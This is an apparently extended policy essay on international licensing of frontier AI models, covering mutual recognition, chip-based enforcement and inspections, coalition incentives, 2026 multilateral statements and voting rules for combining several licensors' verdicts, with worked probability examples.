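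Aviation already works this way. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept each other's airworthiness certificates as long as the issuing country meets minimum international standards, so an airline does not need separate approval for its aircraft in every country it flies to.

The Boeing 737 MAX showed the risk of relying on another regulator's work. European officials had relied heavily on the FAA when they approved the aircraft, so the FAA's poor understanding of MCAS undermined their approval too. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash in March 2019, and the EU did so a day later, without waiting for the FAA, which grounded it the day after that. European officials then did their own review before letting the aircraft fly again, about two months after the Americans did.

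An AI agreement could copy this combination. Members would normally accept each other's licences, but each would receive the test results behind a licence and could immediately suspend the model in its own market. A member that suspended a model should have to give the others its reasons, because otherwise it could use suspensions to protect its own companies.

### Certifying a government's licensing system

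Mutual recognition assumes that the other members' regulators are competent. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an organisation to check. The twelve authors came mostly from universities and research institutes, though two worked at Microsoft. Their plan would work as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for regulating frontier models built for civilian use.
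2. Each government writes the standards into its own law, and its regulator oversees the developers in its territory.
3. An International AI Organization audits that oversight and certifies the country, without certifying any company or model.
4. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
5. Members can also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries.
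6. After a transition period, a country must have both bans in its own law to keep its certificate.

The last step deals with a common weakness of international sanctions, which is that each country would like the others to bear the cost of enforcing them while its own companies keep trading. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country could lose its own certificate, and with it access to everyone else's market. Trager and colleagues point out that governments would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

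Having national regulators deal with developers also protects trade secrets. Governments with leading AI companies would worry that foreign inspectors might copy what they saw, but the international auditors would not normally need to handle the models. However, the auditors would then know less about the models, and might certify a regulator that has excellent laws but poor judgement.

The import ban would be hard to apply to ordinary goods. A customs officer cannot tell by looking at a car whether engineers designed its brakes with an uncertified model. Members could start with AI services sold directly to customers, then require large importers to declare which models their suppliers use.

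International trade law probably leaves room for such a ban if members apply it fairly. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeals body ruled on an American law that banned shrimp imports from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. It accepted the law's purpose but objected that the United States had demanded essentially the same rules of every exporting country and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then began accepting other methods that protected turtles about as well, and a second ruling in 2001 upheld the revised policy. An AI coalition would likewise be safer judging whether foreign regulators get comparable results than requiring them to copy its own system.

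### What aviation audits catch and miss

Trager and colleagues modelled their plan partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Since 1999 ICAO has audited how well governments oversee aviation, including their laws, inspector training and airline licensing. It cannot ban an airline, but other governments can act on its findings.

Thailand's experience shows how countries can, by restricting flights, put financial pressure behind an audit that would be easy to ignore by itself. In 2015 ICAO published a serious warning about how Thai officials had certified airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and the United States later lowered Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai carriers from starting new American routes. Thailand reorganised its regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017.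 The United States did not restore the rating until 2025.

Audits can also miss a lot. In 2020 Pakistan's aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's 860 pilots might have obtained their licences dishonestly. The suspicions came from a Pakistani inquiry, not a routine ICAO audit. The government later cleared many of the pilots, but the EU kept Pakistan's national airline out for more than four years. The United States had scored well above the world average in ICAO's audits before the FAA approved the 737 MAX.

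Auditors of an AI regulator should therefore do more than read its rules and interview its staff. They could choose a few licensed models at random and have another country's evaluators repeat the tests. Those evaluators would need some access to the models, so governments would have to give up some of the secrecy that makes the plan attractive to them.

### An agency backed by access to chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a similar system, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that uses a different mechanism. Governments would first strengthen their own rules. Some already required developers to report their largest training runs. Later, developers would also have to submit a risk assessment, and perhaps get permission, before starting one. Regulators could also decide whether to allow a finished model's release.

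An International AI Agency would then make the national systems consistent and monitor them. It would grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes, starting by evaluating models and only later monitoring governments' compliance and piloting data centre inspections. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully.

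Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified their system of regulation. Members would first give each chip a unique identifier and keep a register, then record who held the chips and check some at random. Later chips could have security features built into the hardware.

Chips are easier to control than cars or software because so few companies can make them. Belfield compares them with the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that restricts nuclear exports. Each of the group's dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

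Inspectors would also need to check whether a data centre was secretly training a model. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with unreported work. Inspectors would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

Suppose a data centre secretly uses 5% of its chips for training, and none of those chips can answer in time. An inspector who challenges 100 random chips has a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of missing all the secret ones. If the secret share is only 1%, that chance rises to about 37%, and the inspector would need to challenge about 500 chips to bring it below 1%. The method is therefore likely to detect a large secret project in a registered data centre, but it can't detect chips missing from the register.

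### What nuclear safeguards did and did not prevent

Nuclear inspectors who check only what a government declares can miss secret weapons work. During the 1980s the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it at a site they had been visiting. In 1997 the IAEA introduced a voluntary additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples.

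The inspectors did better in North Korea, but it made little difference. In 1992 their measurements suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and the IAEA reported the matter to the UN Security Council the following year. The council could not agree on a response strong enough to make North Korea comply. The country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

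Belfield's chip agreement would let members impose a penalty without the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain each have a veto. But suppliers can change their minds for political reasons. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998. The Nuclear Suppliers Group still exempted India from its main restriction in 2008, at the urging of the United States, which wanted closer relations. An important customer for AI chips might get a similar exemption. Smuggling is another problem, and American prosecutors have already brought cases over Nvidia chips sent illegally to China.

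The plan also depends on computing power remaining the main source of progress. Belfield expected leading training runs to reach about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030 and acknowledged that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for the plan. Algorithms have improved quickly, and the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. A country cut off from new chips could therefore train dangerous models on older ones sooner than Belfield expected. It would still need many chips to run those models for millions of customers or in thousands of agents, so the threat of a cut-off would still have some force.

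### Licensing developers directly

An international body could avoid the problem of weak national regulators by making licensing decisions itself. Since 2014, the European Central Bank has granted and withdrawn bank licences in the euro area, while national regulators prepare the applications. A bank that is a major local employer or lends to its own government may have less influence over ECB officials than over national regulators.

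The same reasoning applies to a frontier developer whose home country depends on it for jobs and tax revenue. But euro-area countries already shared a currency, a court and a large body of binding law, none of which the United States and China share. Neither is likely to let foreign officials decide whether its leading company may release a model.

When an important country stays out of a coalition, companies can apply to that country instead, as has happened with deep-sea mining. The International Seabed Authority, created under a UN treaty, controls mining in international waters and makes contracts with companies that member countries sponsor. By 2025 it had spent years negotiating rules for commercial mining without finishing them. That April The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with subsidiaries holding exploration contracts from the authority, applied for permission from the United States,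 which has never joined the treaty and has its own mining law. An AI developer waiting for a slow international licence would be tempted to apply to a country outside the coalition too.

### When a country gains by hosting unlicensed developers

A country outside the coalition might profit from offering developers lighter rules. Suppose it can either join and license its developers, or stay out and host unlicensed ones. The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars a year.

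| | Join | Host unlicensed developers |
|---|---|---|
| Income from AI developers | 3 | 6 |
| Cost of a regulator | −1 | 0 |
| Expected damage at home from accidents | 0 | −2 |
| **Total without trade restrictions** | **2** | **4** |

The country would choose to host the developers. If their accidents were also expected to cost other countries $10 billion, the world as a whole would lose, but the host would have no reason to count that damage.

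Suppose that the host would lose $5 billion if every other country refused to buy its AI services and the goods made with them. If the coalition accounts for a share *s* of those sales, hosting is worth 4 − 5*s* billion dollars. Joining is worth $2 billion, so it is the better choice when *s* exceeds 0.4. A coalition that buys 50% of these exports would therefore change the host's decision, but 30% would not be enough.

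With chip restrictions, the coalition would need a smaller share of sales. If a complete cut-off reduced the host's income from developers by $3 billion, and members controlled a share *c* of the chip supply, hosting would be worth 4 − 5*s* − 3*c*. Members that controlled all the chips could make joining the better choice without restricting any other trade.

The coalition could also make membership more attractive, for example by giving the country $1 billion worth of testing and computing time each year, which might cost less than a trade dispute. Joining would then be worth $3 billion, and the coalition would need only 20% of the host's sales.

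In reality the host would be less certain about all these amounts, and a developer might move before anyone had worked them out. Moving a headquarters is much easier than moving a data centre, which needs land, chips and a lot of electricity. Companies can also gain by threatening to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

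Shipping has had this problem for much longer. Owners can register a ship in a country they have no other connection with, and more than 40% of the world's fleet by tonnage is registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. European countries responded in 1982 by agreeing to inspect foreign ships in their ports. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship wherever it is registered, so choosing a lenient registry no longer protects an owner whose ships use those ports.

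An AI model is harder to stop at a border than a ship because it doesn't have to dock, but companies selling access to it still need customers and payments. Moving abroad delayed enforcement against the cryptocurrency exchange Binance but did not prevent it. Binance left China and then Japan as regulators increased pressure, and for years it would not name a headquarters. US law still applied because Binance had served American customers, and in 2023 it pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion.

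### The statement by 21 countries

Some governments may have begun to form a coalition. On 21 September 2026 the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders and ministers of 20 countries and by the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The Dutch government released a version the next day that listed 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

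The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when AI crossed capability thresholds.

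The statement creates no obligations. The leaders asked companies for "mandatory" testing, but only governments can make testing mandatory, and the signatories did not promise to do so. The possible institution would not license models. It could warn governments that a model had crossed a threshold, but they would decide what to do.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when Stanciuc reported on the statement. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautioned that a missing signature does not amount to opposition. The United States did not think global controls were necessary, while China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement during the country's coming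 G20 presidency.

Seven weeks later, nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, signed a declaration in Paris with nine companies. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta or xAI. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agreed to publish evaluation results in a standard format, leaving out sensitive findings. Developers promised to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

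The declaration also begins to establish mutual recognition. Its signatories commit to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so a British regulator could accept a test that Japanese authorities had developed. But developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate", and no regulator gained the power to refuse a release. The French group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacked means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

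### What the signatories could enforce without the United States

The governments behind the September statement could pass laws barring unlicensed models from their markets. Even one country can get results this way. In late March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, having added an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training.

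Members could make sales in their countries conditional on what a developer does abroad. The US Food and Drug Administration inspects foreign factories that make medicines for American patients, and can block imports from a factory that refuses inspection. Similarly, a developer that wanted German customers might have to let evaluators watch its internal tests in California. The United States could prevent this by forbidding its companies to give foreigners access, as it temporarily did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

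If the whole EU took part, the signatories would make up roughly a quarter of the world economy. As a crude guide, suppose they also bought a quarter of the host's AI exports in the invented example. That would be less than the 40% needed to change the host's decision, but they could make up the difference by controlling a quarter of the chip supply. If Britain and Japan also joined, the signatories would buy nearly a third of the exports and need only about 13% of the chips.

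They might get that control through the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML relies on German companies for mirrors and lasers, and the Dutch and German governments both signed the September statement. But ASML also depends on American components, which gives Washington a say over its exports, and a Dutch embargo on the factories that supply Nvidia would damage economies across the coalition. The threat of an embargo would be more believable against a small country hosting unlicensed developers than against the United States.

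Restricting sales would not affect models that a company used only internally, or open-weight models that people had already downloaded. A determined American developer might accept losing these markets for a while, especially if it expected its next model to be so useful that governments would let it back in. For a company with less money, the next model might not be worth building if it lost a quarter of its potential customers.

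### China's organisation

Two months before the September statement, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. The founders include China, Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes the new body as oriented towards developing countries and as a counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, which is linked to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

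The organisation's official aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). These aims could eventually cover licensing, but they do not create a licensing system.

Its voting rules would let it act without unanimous agreement. A Council of the member countries makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the Council needs two-thirds of its members present and must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend and as few as 14, less than half the membership, could then pass a measure. Magliveras expects these rules may cause problems in the organisation's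 early stages.

Two blocs could weaken each other's licences. A developer that the European signatories had refused a licence might find customers in Russia or Brazil, and a Chinese developer might avoid European rules by selling only to members of the Shanghai organisation. In the invented example, every country that keeps buying from the host lowers *s*. The chip agreement would also be weaker, because China makes its own AI chips, although the best ones come from elsewhere.

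Kazakhstan signed both the Shanghai agreement and the September statement, so it could be a useful go-between for the two blocs. The blocs could begin with narrow agreements that help both sides, such as agreeing to report escaped AI agents or to recognise each other's tests for biological weapons. Neither would have to accept the other's licences.

### Slow treaties, military models and unequal members

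Critics of international licensing can point out that treaties take years. Countries spent nine years negotiating the convention that created the Seabed Authority, and another twelve passed before it took effect. An AI treaty that took as long would describe technology that nobody used any more. Belfield accepts that the proposed institutions might take years or decades to set up.

Governments can move faster if they do not begin with a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, began as a G7 initiative in 1989 and published its first recommendations the next year. It assesses countries and publicly lists those with serious weaknesses. Trager and colleagues used it as another of their models. They wanted governments to agree on the new organisation's structure within six months of a summit, and would let a small group start first. The group would restrict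 trade through ordinary national laws, so its members would not need a treaty to enforce the restrictions, although each parliament would still have to pass a law.

Military AI is a harder problem. The plan by Trager and colleagues excludes AI built under a government's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a developer could train a powerful model under a defence contract and avoid the rules for civilian training. Trager and colleagues reply that military agreements will be slower and harder to reach, and that civilian regulation need not wait for them. The Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft, yet it has made passengers much safer.

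That reply works for products sold to the public. The coalition could require a licence whenever a military model, or a model trained on its outputs, passed into civilian use. But the military exemption would leave people exposed to an accident in a military laboratory, and a licensing agreement would not stop governments from racing to build more capable weapons. Governments would need separate agreements on both problems, perhaps starting with a duty to warn other countries when a military system escapes.

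Poorer countries have reason to worry about the trade restrictions, because a country with no frontier developer might lose access to chips if it could not afford a regulator. Poor ratings under international money-laundering rules can be economically damaging. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that placement on the Financial Action Task Force's "grey list" reduced capital inflows to developing and emerging economies by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

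Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation they propose could monitor companies for governments that want help. Certification could also be simpler for a country with no frontier developers. It might only have to register its large data centres and agree to close any that trained unlicensed models. Members could pay for this according to their wealth. If members refused, poorer countries would have good reason to prefer the organisation in Shanghai.

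The country that hosts the leading companies could still dominate a coalition. It would know the most about the models, and the other members would hesitate to decertify it because they use its companies' products. Trager and colleagues would put countries with and without frontier developers on the organisation's board, along with technical experts and civil society groups. Weighted voting could also limit the host's influence. But the other members would need a milder penalty than decertification, such as refusing to recognise the licence for one disputed model.

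European privacy law shares authority among countries in this way. The regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters leads investigations of it, so Ireland leads cases against Google, Meta and Apple. In 2021 the Irish regulator proposed fining WhatsApp, which Meta owns, between €30 million and €50 million. Regulators in several other countries objected, and their joint board required Ireland to reconsider. The final fine was €225 million. The same procedure could let members of an AI coalition reopen a licence that the host country had granted too easily, provided the host had agreed in advance to accept the result.

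## Combining the verdicts of several bodies

In the WhatsApp case, regulators disagreed about the fine, and European law had a procedure for turning their opinions into one decision. A law that divides the power to license AI needs a similar procedure, which must specify how many bodies have to approve a model and what happens if they split evenly or one never answers.

### When all must approve and when any one may

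People who judge projects sometimes accept bad ones and reject good ones. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz studied how an organisation's structure affects these mistakes. They compared hierarchies, where a project goes ahead only if everyone approves it, with polyarchies, where one approval is enough. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

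Suppose a national agency, a board of academic experts and an allied country's regulator judge AI models independently, and each has a 20% chance of approving an unsafe model and a 10% chance of refusing a safe one. If all three must approve, an unsafe model has a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of getting a licence. A safe model has a 0.9³, or 72.9%, chance, so 27.1% of safe models would not get a licence.

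| Rule | Unsafe models licensed | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of the three must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Any one may approve | 48.8% | 0.1% |

One body working alone would make these mistakes 20% and 10% of the time. Only the majority rule improves on both figures.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how many approvals a committee should require. In licensing terms, their answer depends on this ratio:

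β = (share of models that are unsafe × harm from licensing one) ÷ (share that are safe × benefit from licensing one)

Requiring unanimity instead of a majority lowers the false approval rate by 9.6 percentage points and raises the false refusal rate by 24.3 points. This is worthwhile if β exceeds 24.3 ÷ 9.6, or about 2.5. If one in ten models is unsafe, β reaches that level when licensing an unsafe model does about 23 times as much harm as licensing a safe one does good. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might easily meet that condition. For a model whose worst failure is bad advice, a majority would be better.

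If the harm were more than about 820 times the benefit, even requiring unanimous approval would not be strict enough, and the licensor should refuse every model until the tests improved. Sah and Stiglitz left out this case, but a licensor of the most dangerous models would have to consider it.

More bodies can reduce both kinds of error. If four out of five equally reliable bodies had to approve, they would license 0.7% of unsafe models and refuse 8.1% of safe ones. Both rates are lower than when three bodies must approve unanimously. But more bodies cost more, and Sah and Stiglitz treat cost as the reason no organisation makes perfect decisions. Five AI licensors would also compete for the few people who can test frontier models.

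Reviewing models in sequence costs less than reviewing them simultaneously, because later bodies can skip any model that an earlier one has refused. An unsafe model would need 1.24 reviews on average instead of three. But if each review took two months, a safe model would wait six months for its licence instead of two, and the later bodies would know that the earlier ones had approved it. Because developers replace AI models quickly, simultaneous reviews are probably worth the extra money.

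These voting rules apply only to bodies that answer the same question. If one body tests whether a model can hack computers and another tests whether it can help make weapons, passing the hacking test does not offset failing the weapons test. The model should have to pass every required test before anyone votes on whether to license it.

### What a company gains by controlling one body

If a company controls one of the bodies through money, jobs or political pressure, it can use that body to approve its own unsafe model or refuse a competitor's safe one.

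| Rule | Chance that the company's unsafe model gets a licence | Chance that a competitor's safe model is refused |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 4% | 100% |
| Two of the three must approve | 36% | 19% |
| Any one may approve | 100% | 1% |
| Four of five must approve | 2.7% | 34.4% |

Requiring unanimity makes it hard for the company to get its own unsafe model licensed, since both honest bodies would have to make a mistake. But it also lets the company block any competitor. A majority rule limits that power but gives the unsafe model a 36% chance of being licensed, which is higher than if one honest body decided alone.

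Requiring four approvals out of five is again better than requiring all three out of three in both columns. A country that could afford only three bodies could keep the unanimity rule but make a lone refusal provisional. The body that refused would have to name the test the model failed, and an evaluator chosen by lot would repeat the test. If the model passed, the other two approvals would be enough.

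### When every body relies on the same test report

All these figures assume that the bodies make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that half the time they share one verdict because they all rely on the same test report. The chance of approving an unsafe model is then 20% in those cases, however many bodies sign the licence, and 0.8% in the rest. The average is 10.4%, which is 13 times the chance when all mistakes are independent.

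Adding more bodies would hardly help. If ten bodies all had to approve, the figure would still be about 10%. If the bodies always reached the same verdict, every voting rule would give the same result as a single body.

Regulators have had this problem with glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. Many risk assessments used a review published in 2000 to defend its safety. The journal later retracted the review because of concerns about who had written it, the sponsor's role and possible conflicts of interest, according to the European Parliament's *Genetically modified maize NK603 × T25* (2026). The retraction does not prove that glyphosate is dangerous, but if several favourable assessments all relied on that review, they were weaker evidence than they seemed.

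More levels of approval also do little good if the people at the top never see the evidence. NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after several levels of managers had approved the launch. The night before, engineers at the booster rockets' manufacturer had warned that cold weather could stop the seals from working, but the officials who gave the final approval had not heard about the warning. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) expands earlier work on redundancy into a theory of reliable organisations and applies it to NASA before and after the accident. The theory counts wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals, since an agency could avoid every shuttle loss by never launching.

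AI licensors should judge from separate evidence as well as vote separately. One could examine the developer's own results, another could commission new tests with different prompts and software, and a third could study how employees had used the model. Each would record its verdict before seeing the others' evidence. This would cost more than a single report, so the licensors could share routine tests and duplicate only the tests for the most dangerous abilities.

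### Relaxing because someone else will check

People may work less carefully when they know that others will check the same thing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the plants less secure. He identified three dangers:

- common-mode error, in which one failure defeats several safeguards at once;
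- social shirking, in which each guard relies on the others;
- overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take greater risks.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. Common-mode errors made the system less secure as it grew. Shirking made it inefficient and worsened the effect of common-mode errors. Overcompensation left the system more vulnerable to failure but did not cause a failure by itself.

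Suppose each of the three AI licensors becomes less careful, and its chance of approving an unsafe model doubles from 20% to 40%. If all three must approve and their mistakes are independent, 6.4% of unsafe models get a licence, which is eight times as many as before but still far fewer than the 20% that one careful body would license. If the three instead share a verdict half the time and judge independently the other half, the figure rises to 23.2%, and the public would be better off with the one careful body.

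In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn replied to Sagan that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and do not rule out a benefit from adding more. The calculation supports Bunn's view as long as the bodies have separate evidence. But a thief could steal a model's weights from any evaluator with access to them, so even a careful extra body adds some risk.

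*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) modelled a politician deciding how many agencies to give the same task. Using several agencies could help if their aims differed from the politician's, but less so if even one agency roughly shared those aims. Several agencies could also achieve less than one if each left the work to the others. If the politician could take the task away from an agency, a second one might be unnecessary. A legislature could make shirking harder to hide by publishing each licensor's verdict and reasons separately, then later comparing them with the AI system's accident record.

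### What a deadlock should mean

Political scientists call anyone whose agreement is necessary for a change a veto player. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, argues that change is harder when there are more veto players or their views are further apart. Before 1987, each European Community government could in practice block a new law. A treaty then introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of proposals followed, and the countries completed their single market within five years.

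A body with a veto over a model's release can keep it off the market, but a body with a veto over suspension can keep it there after people have started using it. A law that required unanimity for both decisions would therefore make models hard to withdraw as well as hard to release.

Tsebelis also shows that a veto player whose views lie between those of two others makes no difference. Suppose three licensors agree on the evidence, but one accepts a 1% risk of a serious accident, another 3% and the third 5%. If all must approve, the strictest decides every case and the other two only add delay. Sah and Stiglitz's committees are different because their members want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. Extra licensors are therefore useful for catching factual mistakes, while the legislature should settle how much risk is acceptable.

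When voters split evenly, the law's default decides the outcome. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has five seats but can act with three members, so four commissioners can deadlock. An electricity company can change its rates on 60 days' notice unless FERC blocks the change. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that it could not review a change that took effect after a tie, because the commission had not acted. Congress responded in 2018 by making a tie count as an order accepting the change. Each commissioner must now explain their view in writing, and opponents can appeal.

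In 2021 an even split among commissioners allowed PJM, which runs the grid for about 50 million people, to change the rules of its electricity auctions. Power generators and two state regulators sued. A federal appeals court then used its new power to review such a deadlock for the first time. It considered the commissioners' written explanations and upheld the change.

An AI law should copy the requirement for written explanations, but it should not license a model by default after a tie. If four commissioners voted independently, each with a 20% chance of approving an unsafe model and a 10% chance of rejecting a safe one, licensing models after a tie would let through 18.1% of unsafe models and refuse 0.4% of safe ones. Refusing models after a tie would let through only 2.7% of unsafe models but refuse 5.2% of safe ones. An odd number of seats prevents most ties, but only while every seat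 is filled.

The European Union has been deadlocked for much longer over genetically modified crops. The European Food Safety Authority assesses each crop's risks, and national governments vote on the European Commission's draft decision. A qualified majority needs at least 55% of the countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. According to the European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015), governments had never reached a qualified majority for or against an authorisation since the rules took effect. In an informal vote on one type of maize in 2014, 19 countries opposed it and five supported it, but the result was "no opinion" because neither side had a qualified majority.

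The Commission then has to decide alone. It can't postpone the decision forever, because EU law entitles an applicant to an answer within a reasonable time. A government can therefore vote against a crop to please its voters, knowing the Commission will probably authorise it anyway. In 2026 two committees again gave no opinion on a modified maize, and the Commission renewed the crop's authorisation on 29 June. Nine days later the European Parliament said the Commission had exceeded its powers, and asked it to reform the procedure so that a deadlock would mean no authorisation.

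For an AI licence, refusal is the safer default before release, but only if the bodies have to vote. Otherwise a body could block a model by never answering. Treating silence as approval would be no better. In the example with three bodies, a developer that could keep one silent would raise its chance of getting an unsafe model licensed from 0.8% to 4%, the same as if it controlled that body. OpenAI's blueprint has this weakness because it lets developers release a model if the government evaluator misses its deadline.

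A better rule would set a deadline and name a substitute. For example, if the academic board had not voted within 60 days, a reserve panel would have another 30 days to vote. If the panel did not vote either, the model would stay unlicensed and the developer could ask a court to order a decision. The statute would have to say clearly that a decision is required, because the court in the 2016 FERC case found no such duty it could enforce. EU laws similarly state in advance whether the Commission may act when a committee gives no opinion, as a summary by the think tank cep explains.

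### Suspending a model in an emergency

Suppose the same three bodies review a model already on the market, with the same chances of error. If all three had to agree to suspend a model, they would leave 48.8% of unsafe models in use. If any one could suspend it, that figure would fall to 0.8%, but they would wrongly suspend 27.1% of safe models. Under this second rule, a company that controlled one body could also take a competitor's model off the market.

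A time limit reduces the harm from letting each body suspend models on its own. Any one of the three could suspend a model for 14 days, after which the suspension would end unless at least two voted to continue it. The bodies would wrongly extend the suspension of only 2.8% of safe models. If a company controlled one body, a competitor's safe model would have a 19% chance of being suspended beyond 14 days. A body should also need new evidence to suspend the same model again, because otherwise it could renew the suspension indefinitely.

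European law provides similar powers. The Commission or a single country can block an authorised genetically modified crop if scientific evidence shows that it probably poses a serious risk. EU rules also let some urgent measures take effect before a committee votes. Under the *Article 12 Committee procedure* for a programme that connects public computer systems, such measures last no more than six months.

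By 2015, nine countries had used safeguard clauses against the only genetically modified crop that the EU then allowed farmers to grow. The European Commission said that governments' objections to authorisations mostly reflected national concerns, not scientific ones. An AI regulator that can suspend a model on its own might also do so for reasons unrelated to safety, so the other bodies should have to confirm the suspension quickly.

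### Appeals and repeated applications

An appeal can undo the protection of a unanimity rule. Suppose all three bodies must approve a model, but a developer that is refused can ask a tribunal to decide the case afresh, and the tribunal can approve the model alone. If each body and the tribunal independently have a 20% chance of approving an unsafe model, and refused developers always appeal, the total chance of a false approval rises from 0.8% to 20.6%.

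The tribunal should therefore look for specific errors, such as a test that the evaluators ran incorrectly, and send the case back to the original bodies with instructions. It could grant a licence itself only if the facts left no other reasonable decision.

Repeated applications cause a similar problem. Under majority rule, an unsafe model has a 10.4% chance of approval on the first attempt. If the bodies' errors are independent from one attempt to the next, the chance of at least one approval in three attempts is 28.1%. A developer should have to show what it has changed before it applies again, and the bodies should see the earlier refusals.

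Competitors might also use appeals to delay a licence. An appeal against a FERC order does not suspend the order unless the commission or the court decides that it should. Under the same rule, filing an appeal would not by itself delay an AI licence. A court would still need to act before a developer published a disputed model's weights, because it could not reverse the release.

### Giving some members more votes

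The bodies need not have equal votes. In *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit concerned with technological competition, proposes an international forum in which governments and AI companies would both vote. The forum would agree on standards that national regulators could adopt, but would not issue licences.

The members would include the G20 countries, any other country where a sufficiently large AI developer has its headquarters, and the developers. Under what SCSP calls a double-weighted system, governments together would have twice as many votes as the developers. Each government's share would depend on how many qualifying developers it hosted, with a minimum of one vote. Academics and civil society groups would only advise.

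Suppose that 20 countries join and that 12 companies qualify: six American, four Chinese, one French and one Emirati. If the companies share their votes equally, the result is:

| Members | Votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 6 |
| China | 4 |
| France and the United Arab Emirates | 1 each |
| 16 other countries | 1 each |
| 12 companies | 14 in total |
| **Total** | **42** |

The American government and American companies would together have 13 votes, or 31% of the total. SCSP does not say what majority a decision would need. If a simple majority were enough, the 12 companies could pass a measure with the support of the United States and any two countries that had one vote each, even if the other 17 governments opposed it.

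SCSP has sensible reasons for including companies and giving more votes to countries with large AI industries. Companies lead the development of AI, and a country with a major developer might set up a rival forum if it had little influence in this one. But the system counts some interests twice, because each additional American company would get its own votes and also increase the American government's share. A company might gain by splitting into two developers that were both large enough to qualify.

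This matters less for voluntary standards than for licences. If a licensing body used the same system, developers would vote on their own applications and on their competitors'. The body could instead have developers give evidence without voting, and require majorities of both the governments and the weighted votes. In the example, the companies and their three government allies would then lose, because 17 of the 20 governments opposed them. But the lack of either majority could block a decision, as in the European votes on modified crops, so the body would also need a default outcome for failed votes.

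## Guarding the bodies against capture

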